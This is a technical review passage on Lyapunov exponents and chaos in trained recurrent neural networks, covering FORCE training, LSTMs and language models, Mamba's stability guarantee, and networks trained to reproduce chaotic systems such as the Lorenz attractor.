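Adding an input removes this difficulty. Engelken and colleagues also gave networks of 500 units a periodic input pulse and trained them to respond with an oscillation of varying frequency. The pulses provide a timing reference, so a well-trained network that runs slightly ahead of them returns to the correct timing. No exponent then has to be zero, and λ1 itself measures how stable the response is.

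They compared FORCE with two methods that can change the whole recurrent matrix. Backpropagation through time adjusts the recurrent weights and the readout to reduce the output error. Full-FORCE feeds the desired output into a second network, which serves as a teacher. Full-FORCE then trains the recurrent weights of the network that will perform the task, so that each unit reproduces the activity of its counterpart in the teacher.

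Full-FORCE gave the most negative λ1, on average over ten networks. Its later exponents also approached −1 faster, so small disturbances decayed slowly in fewer directions. Engelken and colleagues describe full-FORCE as the full-rank method, in contrast to FORCE, which makes a rank-one change. The rank of the change can't be the whole explanation, though, because backpropagation also updated the full matrix in their experiment. A more likely explanation is that full-FORCE sets targets for all 500 units, whereas the other two methods set targets only for the output, so the units can vary in ways that don't affect it.

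The comparison covers only one task and one coupling strength, and longer training or a different learning rate might change the ranking. It also covers only the end of training. In the LSTMs of Vogt and colleagues, the spectrum was close to its final shape within a few epochs.

### One stable trajectory in a chaotic network

A negative exponent on the trained response does not show that the rest of the network's dynamics are stable. In *Complexity without chaos*, Laje and Buonomano (2012) measured the stability of both in ten networks of 800 units, with g = 1.8 and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. They had trained each network to repeat its own activity.

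The training target was the network's own "innate" trajectory, the activity of every unit recorded without noise for two seconds after a 50-millisecond input pulse. Over 20 trials, recursive least squares adjusted the recurrent weights so that each unit would follow its own recording, even if the network started from a different state. A different pulse, never used in training, served as a control.

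They estimated λ1 from pairs of nearby trajectories. The table gives the mean over the ten networks, with its standard error.

| Trajectory | λ1 per second |
|---|---|
| Trained pulse, before training | 7.12 ± 0.35 |
| Control pulse, before training | 7.29 ± 0.45 |
| Trained pulse, after training, inside the two-second window | 0.05 ± 0.45 |
| Control pulse, after training | 3.05 ± 0.70 |
| Trained pulse, after training, 8 to 10 seconds after the pulse | 2.75 ± 0.70 |
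| Control pulse, after training, 8 to 10 seconds after the pulse | 2.27 ± 0.60 |

The initial rate of 7.12 per second is 0.071 per time constant, which is consistent with the values Engelken and colleagues give for very large random networks, 0.063 at g = 1.62 and 0.116 at g = 2.03. At that rate, a small difference would grow about 1.5 million times in two seconds if it did not first reach the size of the attractor. After training, the mean rate along the trained trajectory would give growth of only about 10% over the same time.

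We should also expect a value near zero if training succeeded completely. Once the pulse has ended, the network receives no input, so a small shift along the trajectory changes only its timing, just as on a cycle. Even if every other disturbance dies out, λ1 stays near zero as long as the activity keeps moving at a similar speed. However, with a standard error of 0.45 across ten networks, the mean could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 1.1 per second. In one of the ten networks, the trajectories still diverged after training.

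Other tests show more directly that the trained trajectory attracts nearby states. When the networks started from random states, their activity still had a mean correlation of 0.96 with the original recording, compared with −0.17 for the control pulse, which was not significantly different from zero. Laje and Buonomano also trained a network with g = 1.5 on two trajectories, then trained readouts to write "Chaos" after one pulse and "Neuron" after the other. A strong 10-millisecond disturbance in the middle of a word visibly distorted the writing, but the network returned to the trained trajectory over the next few hundred milliseconds. *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves with speed* (2018) later used the same kind of stable trajectory to study how a network can produce one movement at different speeds.

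Beyond the trained window, eight of the ten networks were chaotic again and the other two had settled into cycles. The averages of 2.75 and 2.27 include the two cycling networks, so the eight chaotic ones probably had somewhat higher exponents.

A standard calculation of the Lyapunov exponents discards a warm-up period, which in these networks contains the trained behaviour. It would classify eight of the networks as chaotic, which is correct for their long-run dynamics but does not describe what they learned. Measuring stability during the two seconds that matter for the task requires a finite-time exponent, calculated along the trained trajectory.

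The overall strength of the weights would not have predicted the result either. Stronger weights make a random network more chaotic, but training suppressed the chaos while raising the median absolute weight by about 8%, from 0.136 to 0.147. When Laje and Buonomano shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections, the stability disappeared, although the distribution of weights was unchanged. The stability depends on which connection has which weight, and a single number such as g cannot capture that.

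### How much do the weights have to change?

Some networks can perform a task with almost no change to their recurrent weights. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, developed a mean-field theory in which one parameter, γ, sets how far learning reshapes these weights. All the weights are trainable, and γ enters through the readout:

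y = (1/(γN)) Σ a_i φ(h_i),

where a_i is the readout weight of unit i. Suppose that N is 10,000 and the terms in the sum are of size 1 with random signs. The sum is then around 100, and the output around 0.01/γ. If γ is 0.01, this is large enough for an output of size 1, and training only has to adjust the readout. If γ is 1, the terms must average about 1 with the same sign, so the activity of most units has to line up with the readout. The recurrent weights must change to bring this about.

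Training combines gradient descent with a penalty on large weights and random noise. For very large networks, when the noise is weak, the theory predicts the correlation C(t, t′) between the activity at two times, averaged over all units. The trained network has the C that minimises

S(C) = S_random(C) + (γ²/2) tr(C⁻¹ C_y),

where C_y is the same kind of correlation for the target output. Without the term on the right, the minimum is the activity of the untrained random network, which is chaotic when g is above 1. The added term is large when the network has little activity in the temporal patterns that the target contains, so it favours activity that resembles the target. With a small γ, the random term dominates. As γ grows, the task increasingly determines the activity.

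Clark and colleagues tested this by training networks with g above 1 to produce one period of a sinusoid, lasting ten time constants, with no input. The networks fitted the target well at every γ. When run past the training period, those with a small γ behaved chaotically, while those with a large γ repeated the oscillation. The critical γ between these behaviors increased with g, because stronger random weights produce stronger chaos for learning to overcome. Learning had moved a pair of the recurrent matrix's eigenvalues out of the random disk, and this pair produced the oscillation.

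They did not compute Lyapunov exponents for this boundary. They counted the activity as a cycle if, after the network had run freely for three periods, the activity's correlation with itself returned to 1 at some delay. Since a cycle in continuous time must have an exponent of zero, their result implies that λ1 is zero when γ is above the critical value. Below that value, the rapid loss of correlation indicates chaos but does not give the size of λ1.

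The short training period helps explain why a chaotic network could fit the target. At g = 1.5, a small difference in a random network grows only about 1.6-fold in ten time constants, so an adjusted readout can produce the right output before the chaos has much effect. Laje and Buonomano's two-second window was 200 time constants long. Over that period, an untrained network amplifies small differences in its starting state until they are about as large as the attractor allows, so a readout could have produced a reliable output only if training also stabilised the activity.

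Low training error is therefore weak evidence about the exponents when the task is short compared with 1/λ1. Networks with very different values of γ also performed about equally well on a more realistic task, reproducing the activity of eight muscles in a macaque making 27 different reaching movements. For most networks with g above 1, the activity most closely resembled recordings from the animal's motor cortex when γ was around 0.1, where the weights were largely random but had some learned structure.

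### How local is the stabilisation?

In Laje and Buonomano's measurements, training lowered λ1 by 7.1 per second along the trained trajectory and by 4.2 per second after the control pulse, so roughly 60% of the reduction was not specific to what the network had practised. The exponent fell to around zero only on the trained trajectory, so although the network as a whole became less chaotic, only that path through its states became reliable. With more training, or with less chaos at the start, the networks were more likely to end up in a cycle after the trained window, so the balance between local and general stabilisation depends partly on how long training continues.

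In a FORCE network, stability depends on feedback from the readout. *Flexibility in motor timing constrains the topology and dynamics of pattern generator circuits* (2018) calls such networks "feedback-stabilized" and contrasts them with those of Laje and Buonomano. Because FORCE never changes V, setting w to zero restores the original chaotic network. While the feedback is active, the exponents on the sine-wave cycle describe only small disturbances around that cycle, so they do not rule out other attractors, perhaps chaotic ones, in the same network.

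Whether training removes chaos depends on what the network is trained to produce. *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour* (2011) trained networks to produce irregular sequences of simple actions, and the largest exponent of the complete network was positive in every condition. When the units at the highest level had a short time constant, the highest and middle levels each had a negative largest exponent on their own. In that case, the chaos came from the interaction of the whole network and produced the irregular sequences the task required.

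## Are trained networks chaotic?

Two studies of networks trained on text reached opposite conclusions. Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht, in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, presented a trained LSTM that behaved chaotically. Four years later, Pourya Vakilipourtakalou and Lili Mou, in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found no chaos in either an LSTM or a simple ("vanilla") recurrent network at any stage of training. Both pairs judged chaos from trajectories without computing Lyapunov exponents, and they disagreed partly because they ran their networks in different ways.

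### Divergence without input, cycles with it

When Laurent and von Brecht's 228-unit LSTM received no input, copies started from nearly identical states diverged. When it received real text, even copies that started far apart converged after about 70 steps. If the gap had shrunk to 1% of its original size by then, its average exponential rate of change was about −0.07 per step.

An LSTM can be chaotic with only two units. Laurent and von Brecht built such a network with large random weights and ran it without input. Two states on its attractor that differed by about 10⁻⁷ were far apart after about 50 steps, which implies a largest Lyapunov exponent of roughly 0.3 per step.

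Vakilipourtakalou and Mou trained networks of 300 units on the novel *Anna Karenina*. Without input, every run from a random starting state ended at a fixed point. They then ran the networks in a closed loop, feeding back the most probable word at each step, and started one run from each of about 15,000 words in the vocabulary. Every run ended in a cycle. The average length of these cycles, in words, changed greatly during training:

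| Epochs of training | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla network | 4 | 39 | 234 | 182 | 101 |
| LSTM | 3 | 27 | 2,408 | 3,713 | 4,018 |

The results conflict only for networks without input, and the two studies used different weights for those networks. Laurent and von Brecht trained on news text (the Penn Treebank), using gradient steps of a set length that started at 7 and fell to a third of its previous value every epoch. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

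Vakilipourtakalou and Mou reproduced the chaos reported in earlier papers by using particular weights, but they argue that realistic networks don't have such weights. The 228-unit LSTM is a counterexample, because it was a competent language model for its time. Its perplexity on unseen text was 105.1, meaning that it was about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 105 equally likely ones. But it was a single network, and Vakilipourtakalou and Mou's 15,000 runs also seem to come from one network of each type. Those runs explore each network's states thoroughly but are little evidence of how often training produces chaos. Together, the results show only that some trained LSTMs are chaotic without input and others are not.

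That conclusion may not matter much in practice, since a language model never receives a long run of zero inputs. Laurent and von Brecht reply that a word the network has learned to ignore has nearly the same effect as a zero input. But a small difference takes many steps to grow, and a word that the network does not ignore would soon appear in ordinary text.

### Why a stable network repeats itself

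We should expect these cycles from a network that is stable when it receives text. If differences in state disappear after about 70 words, the next word depends almost entirely on the last 70 or so. There are finitely many 70-word passages, so a network that always picks the most probable word must eventually repeat one, and then repeat everything that followed it. An exception can occur when two words are almost equally probable, because a tiny remaining difference in state can decide between them. If this explanation is right, the two studies agree about networks that receive words.

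Vakilipourtakalou and Mou suggest encouraging chaos so that generated text doesn't become periodic. A simpler solution is to sample each word according to its probability, which breaks the cycles without changing the network's stability.

However, they identified cycles from the output words, which can repeat periodically even when the states do not. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) gives a counterexample from a small language model run in a loop that feeds back a continuous blend of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of a single token. At one setting, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle throughout, yet the largest exponent was 0.091 per step, so small differences in state grew about 1.9-fold with each repetition of the cycle.

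Vakilipourtakalou and Mou checked for this by plotting the hidden states of a few runs, and the states settled onto a small number of points. Their networks also received whole words, so once the words repeated, each network had a periodic input. Its states could remain chaotic only if its Lyapunov exponent under that repeated text was positive.

### What an exponent misses when the output is a word

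Computing the closed-loop exponents would not fully settle whether a trained network is chaotic. When a network feeds back a continuous output, the Jacobian contains a term for the feedback, UW in the earlier notation. When it feeds back its most probable word, a small enough change of state leaves that word the same, so the derivative of the feedback is zero, except at an exact tie between two words, where it is undefined. The feedback term is then zero, and the exponents are those of the driven network reading its own text. They can all be negative even though a slightly larger disturbance would change a word and lead to different text from then on.

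Suppose that λ1 is −0.1 and that a disturbance at first has a 0.1% chance per step of changing the chosen word. If that chance shrinks in proportion to the disturbance, the total chance of changing a word is about 1%, and in the other 99% of cases the disturbance dies out. A disturbance 100 times larger will probably change a word. The disturbed and undisturbed copies of the network then read different inputs, and the exponents do not describe that situation.

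*Chaos in reason* (2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning. After a small disturbance, the original and disturbed runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink, giving a negative finite-time exponent. Eventually one token differed and the distance jumped. The paper concludes that the discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of one overall exponent. For a text generator, it is more informative to report both the driven exponent and the probability that a disturbance of a given size changes a word.

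### How input suppresses chaos

Laurent and von Brecht's LSTM stopped being chaotic when it received text as input, and random networks do the same when they receive noise. Engelken and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms for this effect, saturation and the loss of correlation between successive Jacobians.

In a large random network in discrete time, successive Jacobians are practically uncorrelated already, so saturation acts alone and we can calculate its effect. Mean-field theory gives

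λ1 = ½ ln(g² ⟨φ′²⟩),

where ⟨φ′²⟩ is the squared slope averaged over the units. At g = 2 without input, this average is about 0.34 and λ1 is about 0.16. If every unit also receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.3, the average falls to 0.25 and λ1 to zero. The input from the other units has a standard deviation of about 1.6 at that point, so external input can end the chaos without being stronger than the recurrent input.

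The other mechanism matters in continuous time, where the Jacobian changes gradually. A small difference grows fastest if it stays aligned with the directions the network is stretching. Fluctuating input keeps changing which units are on the steep part of φ, which changes those directions before the difference has grown much.

A network can therefore be locally unstable at typical moments without being chaotic. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba, 2026) maps this regime for noise that is correlated over time. In this regime, some small changes to the network's state would grow without limit if the Jacobian were frozen at one moment, but two copies of the network that receive the same noise converge. When the random input is constant in time, the regime disappears, and chaos begins at the same coupling strength as the local instability. This fits the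 explanation that varying input can prevent chaos by repeatedly changing the directions of growth, which constant input cannot do.

Engelken and colleagues found that, in networks with random weights, strong enough noise made λ1 negative and reduced the entropy rate to zero. Training also shapes the input weights, which can make a network more or less responsive to its input, so the effect has to be measured for each trained network.

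### When shared input fails

Input is much less effective in a balanced network, a common model of brain circuits, if all the units receive the same signal. In such a network, a strong constant excitation from outside meets equally strong inhibition from within. Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues (2022), in *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced firing-rate networks*, analysed the case

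τ dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j V_ij φ(h_j) + √N I_0 + δI_i(t),

where φ(h) = max(h, 0), I_0 is a positive constant and δI_i(t) is the varying part of the input. The weights V_ij are random with a negative mean of −J_0/√N. If δI is the same for every unit, it raises or lowers the average firing rate, and the inhibition responds by cancelling most of it. Averaging the equation over the units shows how thoroughly. With m for the mean of h, the average firing rate is

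ν = I_0/J_0 + (δI − m − τ dm/dt)/(J_0 √N).

In a network of 5,000 units, the √N in the denominator divides the effect of a shared signal by about 71. If each unit receives the signal with its own random phase, the signals average out across the network, so the inhibition has nothing to cancel. The amplitude needed to suppress chaos therefore grows as √N for a shared signal but levels off for signals with random phases.

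In simulations with 5,000 units and slow sinusoidal signals, independent signals of amplitude 10 suppressed the chaos, whereas a shared signal of amplitude 57 left the network chaotic. A shared signal could suppress the chaos at an amplitude of 707.

The cancellation can prevent learning by full-FORCE, in which a student network copies a teacher driven by the target output. Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues trained students of 500 units to produce a sine wave. When the target failed to suppress the teacher's chaos, the test error was usually high, because the student was being trained to reproduce activity that the target did not determine. Training succeeded when the teacher's λ1 was negative, and a few students learned the task approximately from teachers with a slightly positive λ1. When the target had a different phase for each teacher unit, a much smaller amplitude was enough.

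Tanh networks whose weights average zero showed no qualitative difference between shared and independent input. The problem with shared input comes from strong inhibition, so it matters more for models of the cortex than for LSTMs that process text.

### Networks with built-in stability

If chaos disappears under text anyway, a language model may not need the capacity for it. Laurent and von Brecht tested this with a "chaos-free network", which follows the rule

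h_t = θ_t ⊙ tanh(h_{t−1}) + η_t ⊙ tanh(U x_t).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. The gates θ_t and η_t lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from its previous state and the current input.

Without input, the second term is zero. tanh(h) is never larger in size than h, and because the state is bounded, every gate value in θ_t stays below some number less than 1. Each unit therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, and the state goes to zero from any starting point. At zero, the Jacobian is diagonal with the gate values as its diagonal entries, so the exponents are the logarithms of those values. Laurent and von Brecht started training with gates of about 0.73, which corresponds to exponents of about −0.31 per step.

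The proof applies only to the network without input. Under a constant non-zero input, the gates still depend on the state. If θ_t is close to zero, the rule reduces to h_t = η_t ⊙ c, where c is constant and η_t is a sigmoid function of the weighted previous state. This is an ordinary recurrent network, which can be chaotic for suitable weights, so the proof doesn't justify the name "chaos-free" for networks that receive input.

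The chaos-free network, which cannot produce chaos without input, predicted words almost as well as the LSTM. On the Penn Treebank, with 5 million parameters each, its test perplexity was 106.3 and the LSTM's was 105.1. With dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, the perplexities were 74.9 and 74.3 at 20 million parameters, and 72.2 and 71.8 at 50 million. The LSTM's ability to produce chaos without input therefore cannot explain much of its success at predicting words. Laurent and von Brecht leave open whether the same holds for tasks with longer dependencies.

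Some recent language models have a stronger guarantee. Mamba belongs to the state-space models, whose layers update their state by a linear rule:

x_t = exp(Δ_t A) x_{t−1} + B_t u_t.

Here x_t is the layer's state and u_t is its input. The matrices A and Δ_t are diagonal, so each component of the state evolves separately. The layer computes the step sizes in Δ_t from its input and keeps them positive, and its parameterization keeps the diagonal entries of A negative. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) uses this structure to prove that the largest Lyapunov exponent cannot be positive. The Jacobian product is the exponential of a sum, so each Lyapunov exponent is the corresponding diagonal entry of A times the average step size. If the entry is −1 and the average step size is 0.01, the exponent is −0.01.

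The proof for a Mamba layer holds for any input sequence, unlike the proof for the chaos-free network, because the layer's gates do not depend on its own previous state. It also extends to a stack of such layers processing a fixed text. Information passes only upwards through the stack, so there is no feedback between layers that could create a new exponent. The proof no longer applies when the model generates text and takes its own output as input, because this creates feedback from the top layer to the bottom.

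Halloran and colleagues also measured how much low-precision arithmetic changed the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. Transformers look back at all earlier tokens directly instead of using a recurrent state. The table gives the average change in percentage points for two 16-bit formats.

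| | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Pretrained, BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned, BF16 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

These numbers are compatible with the theorem but hardly test it. Pythia has no recurrence in which rounding errors could build up over time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a non-positive exponent. Small models of that generation also scored close to chance on MMLU, so their accuracy could stay the same even if their internal states changed considerably.

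Stable networks can also be faster to compute. A nonlinear recurrent network normally has to compute its states one after another, but another method guesses the whole sequence and then improves all the states in parallel until each follows from the one before. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (2025) links the difficulty of this optimisation problem to the largest Lyapunov exponent. The problem is well conditioned when the exponent is negative, and the parallel method can then be much faster than step-by-step computation. A positive exponent makes the problem badly conditioned.

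### Chaos as a source of variety

Some tasks require chaos, such as imitating a chaotic system or producing an endless irregular sequence without any source of randomness. In the second case, Ruelle's inequality implies that the network's positive exponents must sum to at least the entropy rate of the sequence. A fair choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so a network that makes one such choice every 50 steps must have positive exponents that sum to at least 0.014 per step.

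In *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, Jun Namikawa, Ryunosuke Nishimoto and Jun Tani used a small humanoid robot to train a recurrent neural network. A person guided the robot's hands to grasp a cube and move it among three positions, choosing the next position at random each time. The network learned to predict the resulting sensor and joint readings. Although it had no random component, after training it produced the same movements in new, irregular orders.

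When the highest of the network's three levels was much slower than the others, that level's largest Lyapunov exponent was positive in 94 of 100 trained networks, while the middle level's was negative on average. Removing the slow level left the individual movements intact but made their order much less varied. The chaos was therefore mostly in the level that determined the order of movements. The robot handled the cube more reliably this way than when chaos was spread across the levels.

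The robot could also repeat a training sequence if the network started from the state learned for it, but it departed from the original after about seven movements on average. With shorter training sequences, chaos was less likely, and the slow level often settled at a fixed point soon after the learned sequence ended. The starting state can store a short sequence, so the network can reproduce it without continuing to generate variety.

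In that experiment the irregularity was in the training data. Terada and Toyoizumi (2024), in *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling*, trained networks to express uncertainty. Two groups of sensory neurons gave noisy evidence about which of five directions an object was in. The evidence stayed constant for 200 steps, and at each step the network output one direction. Training aimed to make the frequency of each direction match its probability given the evidence, as calculated with Bayes' theorem.

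Terada and Toyoizumi started their networks just on the stable side of the edge of chaos, with g = 1.05. The learning rule added small random disturbances to the units and adjusted the weights according to whether these reduced the error. As the error fell, λ1 rose from negative to positive. They switched off the disturbances after training, so the remaining variability under constant input came from the network's own chaos.

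A slight change to the starting state of a trained network soon led to a completely different sequence of answers, but the proportions of the answers hardly changed. The positive exponent therefore indicates that the individual answers are unpredictable, but not that the computation is unreliable. The task did not strictly require chaos. The error measure depended only on how often each direction occurred, so a cycle that visited the five directions in the right proportions would have scored just as well.

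## What happens when a network is trained to reproduce a chaotic system?

A network that imitates a chaotic system needs a positive Lyapunov exponent. The network usually first learns to predict the next value in a recorded time series, then runs in a closed loop, with its own predictions as input. In the closed loop, it should keep producing data like the original system's indefinitely.

A network trained on a chaotic system soon stops matching it point by point, however good the network is. Newton and Nicola trained a spiking network and a network with continuous firing rates, each with 5,000 neurons, on the same chaotic signal. Their activity was highly correlated during training but diverged once training stopped. A fair test therefore compares long-run properties, such as the distribution of states, the power spectrum and the Lyapunov exponents. Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using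 Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, call these properties the "climate", as opposed to the weather.

### The Lorenz system

The usual test case is a simple model of atmospheric convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − 8z/3.

Its exponents are about 0.91, 0 and −14.6 per time unit. The first two add up to 0.91 and all three to −13.69, so the Kaplan–Yorke dimension is 2 + 0.91/14.6 ≈ 2.06. The attractor is almost a surface, and a small displacement off it shrinks by a factor of about two million per time unit.

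An error of 0.001 reaches 1 when 0.001 e^(0.91t) = 1, which gives t = ln(1000)/0.91 ≈ 7.6 time units. Starting with an error ten times smaller adds only 2.5 time units.

The equations also provide a check on any computed spectrum. Small volumes shrink at the same rate everywhere in this system, so the three exponents must add up to that rate, −10 − 1 − 8/3 ≈ −13.67. The sum of the values above matches it to within rounding.

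### Why the gradients diverge

A network can learn behaviour that unfolds over many steps through backpropagation through time. But Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) prove in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* that if the network itself produces chaotic trajectories, its loss gradients diverge as the trajectories get longer.

Let θ be one of the weights. It influences the state h_T through every earlier step:

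∂h_T/∂θ = Σ_r (J_T J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{r+1}) p_r,

where p_r is the direct effect of θ on h_r, with the previous state held fixed. The argument then runs as follows.

1. On a chaotic attractor λ1 is positive, so the Jacobian product grows roughly as e^(λ1(T−r)). By Oseledets' theorem, this is true for almost every starting state that leads to the attractor.
2. If the size of a matrix grows without limit, so does at least one of its entries.
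3. Some weights act directly on the unit that corresponds to that entry's column. For such a weight, the sum contains an early effect p_r multiplied by an unbounded factor.
4. The derivative ∂h_T/∂θ therefore diverges, and so does the gradient of the error at step T, which is proportional to it.

In step 4, other terms in the sum could cancel the unbounded one. For example, if every Jacobian is 2 and the direct effects are 1, −2 and zero after that, the first two terms cancel at every later step. The gradient also vanishes if the output matches the data perfectly. The theorem's "always" is therefore a little too strong, but the theorem is a good guide to practice because either case would be a coincidence in a real network.

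At a stable fixed point or cycle, the Jacobian products shrink exponentially instead, and the sum behaves like a geometric series. If the direct effect is 1 at each step and the products shrink by a constant factor of 0.9, the sum never exceeds 10. With a factor of 1.1, the sum would reach about 138,000 after 100 steps. In quasi-periodic motion, which combines rhythms that never quite repeat together, gradients may grow, but not exponentially.

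A better architecture can't prevent exploding gradients when a network learns a chaotic system. If a design keeps all Jacobian products bounded, λ1 cannot be positive, so the network cannot reproduce chaos. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove this for networks with unitary recurrent matrices, which preserve the length of any vector and were widely used to prevent exploding gradients. LSTMs can be chaotic, but then their gradients diverge too.

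This matters more for longer training sequences. For a network that has learned the Lorenz system at steps of 0.01 time units, the Jacobian product grows about 9,000-fold over 1,000 steps and about 6 × 10¹⁹-fold over 5,000 steps.

### Resetting the state to the data

Mikhaeil and colleagues deal with this by resetting the network's hidden state to match the data at regular intervals during training. They find the new state by inverting the linear output layer, so that it fits the current measurement. Since the new state does not depend on the previous one, the Jacobian at the reset is zero and no gradient passes through the reset. The reset also brings the network's trajectory back to the data. They calculate the error before each reset, so it still contributes to training.

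Resetting the network's state at every step would teach it only one-step prediction, while resetting too rarely would let the gradients explode. One suggested interval is ln 2/λ1, the time in which a small error doubles. Here λ1 is the largest Lyapunov exponent of the source system, so it must be known before training begins. It can be estimated from a recorded series by finding pairs of similar states, tracking how the average logarithm of the distance between them grows, and taking the slope of the straight part of the curve. This method yields only the largest exponent.

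They tested the idea on tanh networks, LSTMs and piecewise-linear networks, with data from simulated systems and from two real recordings:

| Source | λ1 per step | Suggested interval in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system (other parameters) | 0.015 | 46 |
| Rössler system | 0.009 | 77 |
| Mackey–Glass equation | 0.0084 | 82 |
| Air temperature in Jena, Germany | 0.016 | 43 |
| Electrical brain activity (EEG) | 0.017 | 41 |

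On the Lorenz data, an LSTM reproduced the attractor best with resets every 30 steps, while intervals of 5 and 200 steps were too short and too long. A small error grows 1.08-fold over 5 steps, 1.6-fold over 30 and 20-fold over 200, so the best interval was close to the doubling time but somewhat shorter. For the Rössler system, the reconstruction presented as optimal also used 30 steps, well below the 77 given by the formula. The formula therefore provides a sensible starting point for a search, not an exact setting.

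All three types of network, including the LSTM, did much worse than with resets when Mikhaeil and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation and only rescaled large gradients. They also trained an LSTM on separate 30-step windows, starting each window either from zero or from the last state of the previous one. This cut the gradients at the same points as the resets, but the results were still poor. So the benefit of the resets must come largely from returning the state to the data.

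The reconstructions were scored by comparing their distributions of states and power spectra with those of the original system. A reconstruction that scores well on both is more likely to have the correct Lyapunov exponents, but is not guaranteed to.

### Why a small one-step error is not enough

Reservoir networks avoid diverging gradients altogether, because regression fits the output weights to the next value and nothing has to travel back through time. Pathak and colleagues trained two 300-unit reservoirs on 100 time units of Lorenz data, sampled every 0.02. The reservoirs differed in the spectral radius of the recurrent matrix, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Both forecast the first few time units correctly, but their closed-loop exponents were very different:

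| | λ1 | λ2 | λ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 0.91 | 0.00 | −14.6 |
| Reservoir with spectral radius 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −10.5 |
| Reservoir with spectral radius 1.45 | 0.01 | −0.1 | −9.9 |

The first reservoir's forecast failed after about 7 time units, roughly when an initial error of 0.002 would have grown to 1. Its output still traced the Lorenz attractor after that, while the second reservoir's output settled into a cycle.

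One reason is that one-step training controls the values of the learned function, but the exponents depend on its derivatives. Adding a ripple of 0.001 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. When the model runs on its own outputs, small errors can also lead it to states the training data never covered.

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, measured the effect of the derivatives directly. Most of their models were neural differential equations, in which a network learns the source's rate of change at each state and there is no separate hidden state. They trained some models on one-step error alone and others on

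‖F_model − F‖² + c ‖DF_model − DF‖²,

where F advances the source by one step, DF is its Jacobian and c sets the weight of the second term.

| Source | True exponents | One-step error only | With Jacobian term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.90, 0, −14.52 | 0.87, 0.009, −4.82 | 0.88, −0.001, −14.54 |
| Rössler | 0.067, 0, −5.41 | 0.001, −0.029, −1.41 | 0.061, 0, −5.38 |

The one-step Lorenz model has nearly the right λ1, but its exponents add up to −3.9 instead of −13.67, and its attractor dimension is 2.18 instead of 2.06. The one-step Rössler model lost almost all of the chaos. Yet the one-step models learned the rates of change about as accurately as the models trained with the Jacobian term.

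The strongly negative exponent is probably the hardest to learn because the Lorenz data lie almost on a surface. They contain plenty of information about movement along the surface but very little about how fast a state off the surface returns to it.

Training on longer predictions helps, since the error after several steps depends on the Jacobians along the way. When Park and colleagues trained on 50-step predictions, λ3 improved to about −10 or −11, depending on the architecture, but one architecture then overestimated λ1 at 0.96. The Jacobian term worked better, but it requires the source's true derivatives, which Park and colleagues could compute from the equations. Someone with only a recording would have to estimate them, which is demanding when there are many variables.

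A model can have accurate derivatives and still have the wrong Lyapunov exponent. For one version of the tent map, a simple one-dimensional chaotic system, the true exponent was 0.32, but the model trained with the Jacobian term had 0.50. Park and colleagues explain this with shadowing. In systems that stretch and contract uniformly, a model with small enough errors in F and DF always stays close to some exact trajectory of the source. But that trajectory may be atypical, as when the one-unit network stays at exactly 0, and its exponents may then differ from the usual ones. Their theorem on accurate long-run statistics therefore assumes that the shadowing trajectory is typical. It also assumes uniform stretching and contraction, which the Lorenz system lacks, so the evidence for that system is experimental.

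### False exponents

A 300-unit reservoir has 300 exponents, and the Lorenz system has only three. The other 297 are false in that they describe the reservoir, not the source. They cause no problem if they are all below −14.6, the lowest Lorenz exponent, but a false exponent of −10 would rank third in the spectrum and look like a property of the source.

A single added variable shows how this happens. Suppose that a filter follows the Lorenz variable x according to

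dz_f/dt = −5 z_f + x.

The filter contributes an exponent of −5, regardless of x. The combined system has exponents 0.91, 0, −5 and −14.6, so its dimension is 2 + 0.91/5 ≈ 2.18. A faster filter, with 20 in place of 5, would leave the dimension at 2.06.

A reservoir driven by data is a more complicated filter, and Hart found that its conditional exponents largely persist when the loop is closed. In his simulations, the closed-loop network's third exponent was approximately the larger of the Lorenz system's third exponent, −14.6, and the reservoir's largest conditional exponent. To recover −14.6 at a sampling interval of 0.02, the reservoir must therefore forget quickly enough that the difference between two copies receiving the same data shrinks by more than 25% per step.

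The estimates became unreliable when the spectral radius was above about 0.8. Pathak and colleagues used a reservoir with a spectral radius of 1.2. Hart attributes their estimate of −10.5 to this effect, whereas they had attributed it to the extreme thinness of the Lorenz attractor. Hart's explanation is more convincing for reservoirs because it predicts how the error changes from one reservoir to another. It cannot explain the −4.82 that Park and colleagues obtained, because a neural differential equation for three variables has exactly three exponents. In their case, the learned derivatives must be wrong.

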